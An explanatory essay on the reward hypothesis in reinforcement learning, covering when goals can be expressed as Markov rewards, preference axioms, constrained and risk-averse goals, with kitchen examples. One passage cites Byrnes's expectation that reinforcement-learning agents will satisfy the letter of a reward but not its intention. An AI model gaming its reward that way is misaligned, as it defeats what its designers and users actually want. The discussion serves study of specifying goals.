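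Reward can still produce intelligence. Turner's robot becomes good at tidying because of its reward, whatever goal it ends up with. But an agent that refuses a highly rewarding drug is not maximising that reward, so we cannot assume that an agent uses its abilities to maximise the reward that produced them.

### Did evolution maximise anything?

Silver and his co-authors treat reproductive success as one possible reward that drove the emergence of natural intelligence. Hamidi and Deacon reply that survival is more like a threshold than a quantity to maximise. A creature meets the threshold if it lives long enough to reproduce. Creatures as different as grass and grasshoppers meet it, and there is no fact about which is better. Drives work similarly within a single life. An animal has to keep its temperature and its risk of death within limits rather than make either as low as possible.

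They accept that natural selection improves creatures within a niche, but argue that much of life's variety comes from organisms escaping competition by finding new niches. On this account, evolution is not progressing towards a single goal.

A pass mark can be written as a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, so the comparison does not show that evolution lacks a reward. But it does show that such a reward explains little, because if grass and grasshoppers both receive it in full, it can't be why only grasshoppers have eyes. We would have to explain that difference by their bodies, histories and niches.

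### From human data to experience

Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that systems trained on human data cannot go far beyond human knowledge, partly because people who rate a machine's ideas will not reward ideas they fail to appreciate. They propose agents that learn over months or years from *grounded rewards*, which measure the consequences of an action. Instead of asking an expert to judge a recipe, for example, the agent would have someone eat the cake and report whether it was tasty.

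"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) repeats the suggestion that even one reward drawn from the environment might be enough to produce broad intelligence. But it also acknowledges a problem that "Reward is enough" (2021) had left aside: a machine pursuing a single reward would not obviously do what its users want. It proposes a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's satisfaction would correct the combination over time. The paper says that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

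Ana's example shows one reason why it might not. If the agent asks her about the cake right after supper, she will say it was delicious. If it asks at midnight, she will say she should not have had it. Both reports are grounded in experience, but the agent still needs a rule for combining them.

In his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI may consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make them care about people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that their reward functions will be written in code, not ordinary language. He therefore expects a return of failures that are less severe in current language models, where agents satisfy the letter of a reward but not its intention.

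Reinforcement learning has become a standard part of training language models, and Silver and Sutton cite some of the results as support. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model, when given the right incentives, had developed advanced problem-solving strategies without anyone teaching it them. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

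These results are good evidence that a simple reward can lead a machine to methods that nobody showed it. They are much weaker evidence that reward is enough, because the systems had already learned a great deal from people. A language model trained on millions of explanations may need only a little further training with reward to start reasoning well. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this kind of training, since a computer can check a proof.

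A better test would leave out the human data. Silver has said, in a talk covered by Physics World, that giving a machine existing human knowledge does not answer the question of how it can learn to solve problems for itself. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, is scaling up reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. If that produced broad intelligence, it would strongly support the conjecture about trial and error. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the environment might have been too simple or the learning method too weak.

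### Which reward would a person be maximising?

Even if the hypothesis is true and all of Ana's abilities serve some reward, we could not work out the reward from the abilities. The less the choice of reward affects an agent's intelligence, the less we can infer about the reward from that intelligence. Silver and colleagues themselves say that a squirrel would develop much the same perception and movement whether it was avoiding hunger, avoiding pain or trying to live as long as possible.

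Reproductive success may be the best candidate for a single reward behind human abilities, but Ana's friend would serve her badly by shopping to maximise her number of descendants. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals need not represent reproduction as a goal. Evolution gave them other desires that tended to result in offspring. A taste for sugar probably helped Ana's ancestors get enough energy, and now it helps explain why she eats cake every night.

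The signals Ana's brain learns from match what she wants more closely, but if Turner is right, she doesn't necessarily want whatever strengthened her habits. A full history of the rewards that shaped her might explain both her craving at eight o'clock and her promise at breakfast, but her friend might still not know from it which one to act on.

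## When can a goal be written as a reward?

Whether a goal can be written as a reward function depends partly on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a single fixed policy, a reward always exists. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) give +1 for every action that follows the policy and −1 for every other action. The policy then earns 1 at every step, the most any policy can earn. This reward is almost the same as R_π, which fits any behaviour without explaining it, and it has a similar weakness. It identifies the best policy but ranks the others only by how often and how soon they depart from it. If a robot has to reach a flag without touching a fire, walking into the fire is much worse than standing still, but we can't learn that from the best route alone.

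### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, therefore consider three richer definitions of a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all other policies unacceptable
- a policy ordering, which may leave some pairs of policies uncompared
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning courses of events of a fixed length. An example is "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach a halfway point in under twenty".

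A Markov reward captures a task if the returns from the starting state agree with the task. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the strict version of this definition requires them all to share the highest return, while the looser version requires only that each have a higher return than every unacceptable policy. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward captures. We can set both of their counterexamples in Ana's kitchen.

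#### The steady-state counterexample

Suppose Ana starts out rested, and the only acceptable policy is to eat fruit when rested and cake when sluggish. Fruit keeps her rested, so she never becomes sluggish. She always eats fruit, just as she would under a policy of eating fruit in both states. The two policies therefore have the same return under every reward function, so no reward can make one acceptable and the other not.

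The reward of +1 and −1 makes the required policy optimal here, but the fruit-only policy ties with it. If we also compared the policies from a sluggish start, they would no longer tie under the same reward.

#### The entailment counterexample

Comparing policies from every state does not help with the other counterexample, in which the agent should do different things in two states. Suppose the states are lunch and supper, which alternate regardless of what Ana eats. She wants variety, so she should have fruit at one meal and cake at the other, in either order.

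Let L(x) be the reward for eating x at lunch and S(y) the reward for eating y at supper. If she repeats the same two meals every day, her return from the first lunch is

V(x, y) = [L(x) + γS(y)] / (1 − γ²)

It follows that

V(fruit, cake) + V(cake, fruit) = V(fruit, fruit) + V(cake, cake)

because each food appears once at each meal on both sides. If both varied policies had higher returns than both monotonous ones, the left side would be larger. No Markov reward can therefore capture Ana's wish for variety. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the effects of the actions would not help.

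A blog post with the same title as the paper, by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), gives a more natural example. A robot should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is good depends on which way the robot was already going, and a reward based only on the current square cannot reflect that.

Both tasks become easy to express as rewards if the state includes a little more of the past. If the state at supper records what Ana had for lunch, a reward of 1 for a supper that differs from lunch is enough.

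The equation also shows how the strict and looser versions differ. Suppose Ana accepts every policy except the one where she eats cake at both meals. If the three acceptable policies have equal returns, then by the equation the fourth must have the same return, so the strict version fails. The looser version works with a reward of 1 for fruit and 0 for cake. There are 15 possible sets of acceptable policies for these two meals, and a reward can express 9 of them in the strict version and 13 in the looser one.

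### Finding the reward, or showing that there is none

Larger tasks need a systematic method. Abel and colleagues start from the fact that the return of a policy π can be written as

V^π = Σ ρ_π(s,a) R(s,a)

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. The number ρ_π(s,a) is how often the policy is expected to take action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. "Policy 1 is better than policy 2" is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a task is a list of such inequalities.

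Linear programming, a standard technique for such problems, can then look for a reward that satisfies the whole list. The algorithm requires each better policy to score higher by at least a margin ε and makes ε as large as possible. If the largest possible ε is above zero, the algorithm returns the reward. Otherwise no suitable reward exists. The margin also excludes the zero reward, under which all policies tie.

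The list could be very long, since ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 policies. But for a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare each one with the unacceptable policies that differ from it in a single state, and in this example each has at most 20 such neighbours. This is enough because any policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. An unacceptable policy improved this way must pass through one of these neighbours, so it cannot be better than that neighbour.

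Deciding whether some reward captures a given policy ordering takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that rewards can be any numbers. If they can only be 0 or 1, the decision is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case.

The algorithm can also search for one reward that works in several environments by combining their inequalities. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and none that works in both. The proof uses an example in which rewards depend only on the state, and the actions "stay" and "switch" swap effects between the two environments. The acceptable behaviour keeps the agent in one state in the first environment and in the other state in the second, so the reward would have to favour a different state in each. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore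 be unable to write a suitable reward.

#### How common are tasks without a reward?

Abel and colleagues tested how often a random task can be written as a reward. Their standard environment had four states and three actions, which allows 81 policies. The discount factor was 0.95, and each task had two acceptable policies. They varied six features, such as the number of states or acceptable policies, and drew 200 random tasks for each setting.

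In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. Tasks had one clearly more often under the looser version than under the strict one. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and fell most strikingly as those policies became less alike. This is consistent with the variety example, whose two acceptable policies differ in every state. The researchers caution that the trends may be specific to their small environments, and random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people care about.

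They also tested a reward that the algorithm built for a grid with a flag and a fire, where the robot slipped sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. The task had two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. With the constructed reward, a standard learning program quickly adopted one of these policies in tests of 50 runs with 250 attempts each. With the usual reward of 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour because that reward described a different task.

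### Four axioms for preferences

The algorithm checks one task at a time. A more general approach is to find the conditions a preference must meet for a reward to represent it. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is a finite record of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the preference must also cover probability distributions over histories, such as a 70 per cent chance of one history and a 30 per cent chance of another. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good.

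In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used four axioms to work out when such a preference can be represented by numbers. In the versions below, A, B and C are any distributions over histories.

- **Completeness.** Either A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both. Ana may like an apple and a banana equally, but she may not have no view about how they compare.
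- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Ana may not prefer fruit to cake, cake to tart and tart to fruit.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better. If Ana prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers "heads an apple, tails chocolate" to "heads a banana, tails chocolate", however biased the coin.
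- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If Ana likes chocolate best and a banana least, there is some chance of chocolate rather than a banana that she would swap evenly for an apple.

A preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that preferred distributions have higher expected utility. The zero point and scale of u are arbitrary.

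These axioms already make one version of the reward hypothesis true. After any history h, let the reward for the next step t be the utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up along a history to its total utility, apart from a constant. Ana wants variety, so cake at supper earns 1 if she had fruit at lunch and 0 if she had cake. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. A Markov reward requires a further condition on how preferences relate to the past.

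### What a Markov reward adds

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a fixed discount factor excludes some preferences that seem reasonable. He imagines someone who walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths, and who can jump down to a lower path but not climb back. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. He also assigns values to several routes that involve jumping down.

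Suppose that going straight from the middle path to the low one is worth 80, and waiting one step first is worth 70. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever is worth −20. If the corresponding values from the high path are 70 and 60, the reward for a step there must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and staying forever is worth −30. The middle path therefore has a higher value than the high one, although the walker prefers the high one. Pitis proves that no fixed discount factor below 1 avoids this problem.

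Letting the discount factor vary solves this problem. All the values in this example fit if a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875, and a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5.

Pitis derives this more flexible form from the four axioms and three others. Under one of the added axioms, actions the agent never gets to take are irrelevant, which excludes the steady-state counterexample. The other two require plans to stay consistent over time and the distant future to matter less and less. The discount factor may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run.

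He also proves that, for any fixed discount factor, some reward correctly identifies the best policy and its value. Such a reward can go wrong only in how it orders worse policies. That would not matter to an agent that always finds the best policy, but it could matter a great deal to anyone who has to choose among imperfect policies.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh simplify the conditions by comparing finite trajectories. They add a single axiom, *memorylessness*, to the original four. It says that if two possible futures follow the same past, we can ignore that past when we compare them. The utility of a step t followed by a trajectory τ then has the form

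u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

where m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that comes later. A stronger axiom, *additivity*, makes every multiplier equal to 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. A still stronger one makes utility depend only on where a trajectory begins and ends. That suits chess, where only the result counts, but not figure skating.

#### The fifth axiom, step by step

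Bowling and colleagues use a related condition that covers discounted sums, plain sums and long-run averages together. Write t·A for a step t followed by a history drawn from A. The idea is that putting t in front of both A and B should shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

This mentions utilities, but an axiom should mention only preferences. Moving the negative terms across gives

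u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Dividing both sides by 1 + γ(t) makes the weights on each side add up to 1, so we can read them as probabilities. Each side is then the expected utility of a gamble, and the equation says that the two gambles are equally good. This is the fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*:

| | Probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) | Probability γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | t, then A | B |
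| Equally good gamble | t, then B | A |

Suppose t is a dull bus ride, A is a good dinner, B is a poor one, and γ(t) is 1. Ana chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads means the bus ride and then the good dinner, and tails means the poor dinner straight away. In the second, heads means the bus ride and then the poor dinner, and tails means the good dinner straight away. The axiom requires her not to care which dinner the bus ride delays. If γ(t) were 0.5, the odds in each gamble would be two to one in favour of the bus ride, because the delay would halve the importance of the dinner.

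The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t), both depending only on the current step, such that expected utility represents the preference and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h, with the empty history worth 0.

The proof starts with the utility function u that the first four axioms supply. We can set the utility of the empty history to 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. We apply the fifth axiom with h in place of A and the empty history in place of B. Because the empty history has utility 0, the term γ(t)u(B) vanishes, leaving the equation in the theorem. Conversely, the equation gives u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) = r(t) for every h. The right side does not depend on h, so any two histories satisfy the fifth axiom.

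If γ(t) could be any positive number, the fifth axiom would amount to memorylessness. If it is always 1, the axiom amounts to additivity.

#### Back to the counterexamples

The theorem explains the two counterexamples differently. The steady-state task requires preferring one policy to another although both produce exactly the same histories. This conflicts with Bowling and colleagues' starting assumption that policies matter only through the histories they produce, rather than with any axiom about histories. Someone could reject that assumption. For example, an employer may want a guard who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one.

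Ana's wish for variety is a preference about histories, which we can represent by giving a varied day a utility of 1 and a monotonous day a utility of 0. It satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth. Let A be cake at supper and B be fruit at supper. After fruit at lunch, Ana prefers A, so the fifth axiom requires u(A) to be greater than u(B). After cake at lunch, she prefers B, so it requires u(A) to be less than u(B). No choice of γ(t) can make both true.

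Ana's preference violates the fifth axiom because the record of a single step leaves out something she cares about, not because wanting a varied diet is irrational. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing the agent's observations from those of a designer who sees more and supplies the reward. If the designer remembers what Ana had for lunch, her preference can satisfy the axiom. Violating the fifth axiom is therefore often a reason to describe the situation more fully, whereas violating one of the first four raises doubts about whether any single number could represent the goal.

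### Which axioms could a reasonable person reject?

Ana's cake habit is not evidence against the axioms. People often choose inconsistently, but Bowling and colleagues point out that a goal is distinct from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. The axioms would be in doubt only if someone could have a goal that violated them after thinking about it carefully.

Completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt. Suppose Ana cannot say whether a week of healthy meals would be better or worse than a week of her grandmother's recipes. If the two weeks had equal utility for her, a small improvement to either one, such as a free coffee, would make her prefer it. If she still cannot say which is better, she has no ranking of the two weeks, and no utility function can represent that.

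In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues connect this problem to the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that we may be unable to compare, such as happiness and justice. Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Similarly, one week may be better for Ana's health and the other better for remembering her grandmother, without either being better overall.

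The friend has to cook something, but choosing one week does not require believing it is better, and Ana might be equally content for the friend to choose the other. So having to choose does not make a comparison unavoidable, but it does show that incompleteness need not stop anyone from using a reward. Abel and colleagues (2021) count a reward as capturing an incomplete policy ordering if it agrees with every comparison in the ordering, whatever it implies about the remaining pairs. Bowling and colleagues require the reward and the preference to agree on every pair, so no reward can capture an incomplete preference.

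The stricter standard seems right for a machine that will act on the reward. The numbers the friend picks to fill the gap imply an exchange rate between health and recipes. A capable machine would apply that rate everywhere, and might give up all the recipes for a modest gain in health, a trade Ana never said was worth making.

The case against independence is weaker. Suppose Ana has one slice of cake and two nephews. She thinks giving it to either nephew would be equally good, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. Independence forbids this preference, because it requires a gamble between two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as either outcome. We can usually restore the axiom by including the fair toss in the history and counting it as part of the outcome. This does not answer every objection, and some cautious attitudes to risk also conflict with independence.

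Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is terrible. Ana may say she would accept no chance of death, however tiny, for a nicer pudding, but she accepts such a chance if she crosses a busy road to buy one. Transitivity is the hardest axiom to give up, because someone with circular preferences among three foods has no best choice when all three are available.

### Rewards as a notation for preferences

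Abel and Ho use a distinction from linguistics to describe what these theorems are about. They treat a reward function as *syntax*, a form of notation, and a preference between policies as its *semantics*, or meaning. A reward of 7 has a meaning only once we have a rule for combining rewards, such as a discounted sum, and a rule for turning the totals into a preference.

On this view, two rewards mean the same thing if they lead to the same preference, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event. The wellbeing reward and the fruit reward are two ways of writing one goal in Ben's kitchen, and potential shaping rewrites a reward without changing its meaning. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself for each day she beats the previous day's time. Without an equal penalty for getting slower, her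 best plan would be to slow down and speed up repeatedly. Adding the penalty preserves the meaning of her original goal.

The comparison also helps explain why we might want to write down a goal rather than just specify a policy, since goals can be combined in ways that policies cannot. Suppose a rat has learned one route that collects a large cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the routes might send it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. If we instead combine the goals and then plan a route, the rat collects all three.

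Markov rewards suit *dynamic programming*, an efficient planning method that computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Abel and Ho list several notations that can express more than Markov rewards, including temporal logic, which can state requirements about the order of events. They leave open which notation is best and whether a theory of goals should start from rewards or preferences.

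Their summary overstates the 2021 result, which shows only that some environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward captures. They present it as showing that every finite environment has such a set. But in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always works.

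## Which goals cannot be written as a reward?

The axioms determine when a reward can represent a preference, but it is hard to tell whether a particular goal satisfies them. Skalse and Abate instead directly examined three kinds of goal that people often have: balancing several objectives, avoiding risk, and keeping options open. In a 2022 workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, they proved that Markov rewards cannot express many such goals, and concluded that this was enough to "disprove the reward hypothesis". They made the same case in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). Its more cautious title is justified because Sutton's hypothesis refers only to a "received scalar signal" and does not require the signal to depend on the current step alone.

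### How much must a reward get right?

Skalse and Abate count a reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks all policies in the right order. A weaker standard would require only that the right policy rank highest, which a Markov reward can always achieve if the goal is one fixed policy. They use the stricter standard because nobody can find the best policy for a complex task such as controlling a robot. Training produces an imperfect policy, so the reward has to distinguish better imperfect policies from worse ones. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which Skalse co-wrote, uses the same standard for the same reason.

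This standard may be too demanding, since a reward fails it by misordering any two policies, even two that nobody would consider. Suppose Ana's health comes strictly first for her, and her grandmother's recipes matter only to break ties. A reward of 1,000 for each point of health and 1 for each recipe point gets most comparisons right. But losing 0.001 points of health to gain 2 recipe points would raise the reward, so Skalse and Abate would say that the reward does not express her goal, though Ana might not mind. Knowing how much worse off an approximate reward could leave her would be more useful, but they leave that question open.

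Some goals fail the easier standard too. Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies can be exactly the best policies under some reward only if it contains every policy that chooses from a fixed list of acceptable actions in each state, and no others. "Always go in the same direction" and the robot's task of circling the grid do not have this form. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" does not have it either, because a reward that makes the three moves equally good also makes it fine to play rock every time.

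### Several objectives at once

Suppose Ana's friend cooks for her and keeps one score for health and another for recipes. Each score has its own reward function, R₁ or R₂, and its own expected return, J₁ or J₂. The friend can use any rule that ranks policies by these two returns. Skalse and Abate's first theorem covers rules of this kind for any number of objectives k. It states that if some Markov reward gives the same ranking as the rule, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too:

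R(s,a) = w₁R₁(s,a) + … + w_kR_k(s,a)

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return depends linearly on how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the rule depends only on J₁ to J_k, two policies with the same values of J₁ to J_k must also have the same return under the single reward. A linear function that cannot change while J₁ to J_k stay fixed must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

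The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result about groups in 1955. If a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, the objectives take the place of the group's members. Their theorem needed a separate proof because there can be infinitely many courses of events, and policies can produce only some of the possible probability distributions over them.

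To see what the theorem excludes, suppose the friend wants to maximize the lower of Ana's two expected totals. A healthy meal adds 1 health point, one of the grandmother's recipes adds 1 recipe point, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Friend's policy | Health | Recipes | Lower total | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy meal every evening | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10w₁ |
| Recipe every evening | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10w₂ |
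| Toss a coin each evening | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5w₁ + 5w₂ |

The friend's rule ranks the first two policies equally, so the weights must be equal. But then the coin toss gets the same weighted sum as the other two, although the friend prefers it. No weighting gives the right ranking, so no Markov reward does. The result is poor even by the easier standard, because equal weights make every policy, including the coin toss, tie for best.

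Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules, each of which a Markov reward can express only in special cases:

- A *lexicographic* rule puts one objective strictly first and uses the next only to break ties. It fails if at least two of the objectives rank policies in ways that are neither the same nor exact opposites, ignoring any objective that ranks all policies equally.
- A *worst-case* rule, like the friend's, looks at the lowest total. It fails unless one objective has the lowest total under every policy.
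- A *threshold* rule counts how many objectives reach a set minimum. It fails if some policies reach one of these minimums and others miss it.
- A *constrained* rule first requires a minimum on one objective and then maximises another. It fails unless both objectives rank policies identically or the minimum makes no difference to the ranking.

Constrained goals are common in engineering. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Szepesvári used them to challenge the reward hypothesis, remarking that the problems we want to solve are usually easiest to specify with several objectives. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that rewards which stay the same over time cannot express a broad class of goals that includes constrained ones. In Ana's case, suppose the friend must provide at least 4 points of health and otherwise as many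 recipes as possible. The best plan is to cook a healthy meal on 40 per cent of evenings. Under a weighted sum of health and recipes, the best plan is either healthy meals every evening or recipes every evening, unless all plans score the same.

### Are constrained goals rational?

Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained goals can violate independence and continuity, two of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. In their example, an agent goes left (L) or right (R) twice. The main reward totals 1 for LL and RL, and 0 for LR and RR. A second reward totals 1 for RR and −1 for the other three sequences. The agent must maximise the expected main reward while keeping the expected second reward at zero or above.

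| Gamble | Main reward | Second reward | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: even chance of RL or RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B: LL for certain | 1 | −1 | No |
| Even chance of A or RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The agent prefers A to B because B breaks the constraint. If A and B are each mixed with a 50% chance of RR, the preference reverses, because RR makes up for B's shortfall. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

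Continuity fails in a similar way. An even chance of LR or RR is allowed but has a main reward of 0, so it is worse than A and better than LR alone, which is not allowed. By continuity, some gamble between A and LR should be exactly as good. But A only just meets the constraint, so adding any chance of LR breaks it. (Bowling and colleagues print RR instead of LR here, which must be a slip, because RR is allowed.)

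A defender of the reward hypothesis can therefore reasonably argue that nobody should have such a goal. Suppose the agent flips a coin to choose between RR and LL and gets LL. If it then applies the constraint again, LL is no longer allowed and A is better, so the agent wants to abandon the plan it has just chosen.

But a constraint can apply to a plan as a whole. A safety rule might allow a dam at most a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year. During a severe storm the chance may be much higher, but the engineers have not broken the rule and need not regret their design. Engineers also deliberately write constrained goals and have learning algorithms that pursue them. If we count only preferences that satisfy the axioms as goals, we protect the reward hypothesis, but it no longer covers everything people mean by a goal.

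### Caution about risk

Skalse and Abate's second kind of goal involves caution. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent this with a *concave* utility function, in which each extra point of reward adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the reward, the guaranteed 5 has a utility of 2.24, while the gamble has an average utility of only 1.66.

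An engineer might hope to build this caution into the reward, so that an ordinary agent maximising the new reward would avoid the gamble. The second theorem shows that this is generally impossible with Markov rewards. Let G₁(ξ) and G₂(ξ) be the returns that two Markov rewards give to a course of events ξ. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and both returns rank all courses of events in the same order, then

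G₁(ξ) = b G₂(ξ) + a

for some number a and some positive number b. The engineer can change the scale and the zero point but not the attitude to risk. This excludes the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utility functions that economists commonly use to represent caution.

If an agent's goal is to maximise the square root of its total points, then ignoring discounting, its first point should add 1 and its fifth only 0.24. The reward for the same step would therefore depend on how many points the agent already had, which a Markov reward does not allow.

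The proof uses the condition on the discount factor to ensure there are no gaps between possible returns. With a factor of 0.5, for example, an agent that gets either 1 or 0 at each step can achieve any return from 0 to 2, just as binary digits can represent any fraction. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the theorem needs this condition, but practical discount factors are nearly always higher than 0.5.

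A more important condition is that the theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in the real environment. If we count only possible sequences, there are exceptions. In an environment that branches like a tree, where the agent never returns to an earlier state until it reaches an end point, a Markov reward can transform the return in any way. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight, because the designer would have to know the environment in detail and the reward would not work in other environments. But the exception suggests a remedy for other environments, which is to add a record of the past to the state. The current state then determines everything that has happened so far, as it does in a tree.

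### What a running total can recover

Often the record can be very short. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a single number to the state, which they call the *stock*. Without discounting, it is a starting value plus all the reward received so far. If the designer wants to score the final total with a function f, the agent's reward for each step is the change in that score:

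new reward = f(stock after the step) − f(stock before the step)

These changes add up to the final score, just as changes in utility do when a reward depends on the whole history. If f is the square root and the starting stock is 0, the agent prefers the certain 5.

The same method works for goals other than getting as much as possible. Suppose an agent should collect exactly three apples. Each apple adds 1 to the stock, which starts at −3, and f(x) = −|x|. Each of the first three apples then earns 1 point, and a fourth loses 1. Starting the stock at −1 makes the same agent collect one apple, so the same reward works for different targets.

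Discounting complicates this. The stock then has to grow to compensate for the shrinking value of later rewards:

stock after = (stock before + reward) / γ

The method now works only if, for some α between 0 and 1, f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0) for every stock c. The square root meets this condition: when γ = 0.9, √(0.9c) is about 0.95√c, so α is about 0.95. For the square root, however, the result covers only tasks of limited length. Exponential utility does not meet the condition, so the state would also have to include the elapsed time.

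Some goals cannot be written as a reward even when the reward can depend on a record of the past. Consider again the friend who wants the lower of Ana's two totals to be high. If the friend wants the lower of the actual totals to be high on average, a stock with two numbers is enough. But if the friend compares the two expected totals, as in the table above, no record helps. That rule prefers a coin toss between two equally good menus to either menu alone, which violates independence, and a reward that depends on the whole past must still satisfy independence. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their method has the corresponding limit and can turn only expected utilities into rewards.

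Some kinds of caution cannot be written as a reward. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If its goal penalises variance heavily enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A policy that ignores the first result cannot do this. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their fifth axiom and say that including more information in the state overcomes it.

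If the first result is added to the state, a reward can make this policy the best one, but it still cannot rank all policies correctly. Suppose the goal is to maximise the average minus four times the variance. An even chance of 0 or 1 then scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is worse than a guaranteed 0, although 1 is better than 0. This violates independence, so the first four axioms already rule out a reward that gives the full ranking.

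*Conditional value-at-risk*, a common measure of caution, is similar. It averages only the worst results. Over the worst half, the certain 5 scores 5 and the gamble scores 0. No reward reproduces the full ranking by this measure. But Ávila Pires and colleagues, building on work by Bäuerle and Ott, show that an agent can find the best policy by minimising its average shortfall below a well-chosen target. With a target of 5, the certain option has no shortfall, while the gamble falls short by 2.5 on average.

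They also describe a goal that scores a plan 1 if its return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise, so any chance of a negative return is equally unacceptable. This score is not an expected utility, so no reward can express it. Their planning method, which calculates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average, can still find the best policy for this goal when there is no discounting and the task has a limited length.

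The example is weaker as a practical objection to rewards. A reward of −1 for finishing below zero has the same best policies as the original goal whenever a completely safe plan exists. The difference is that, under the reward, a 50 per cent chance of failure is worse than a 1 per cent chance, which many people would consider an improvement.

### Goals about what could happen

Suppose a robot must always be able to return to its charging dock, whether or not it does. Skalse and Abate call such goals *modal*, after the philosophical term for facts about what could or must be true. They represent a modal goal by a reward R◇(s, a, τ), where τ describes how the environment responds to each action. The same action in the same state can then receive different rewards in different environments.

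Their third theorem shows that for any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies in the same way. It also shows that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment never affects the ranking.

Suppose the cellar door in one building locks behind the robot. The designer can give a reward of −1 for entering the cellar. In another building, the balcony door locks instead. The old reward would keep the robot out of the cellar for no reason and would not stop it from getting stuck on the balcony.

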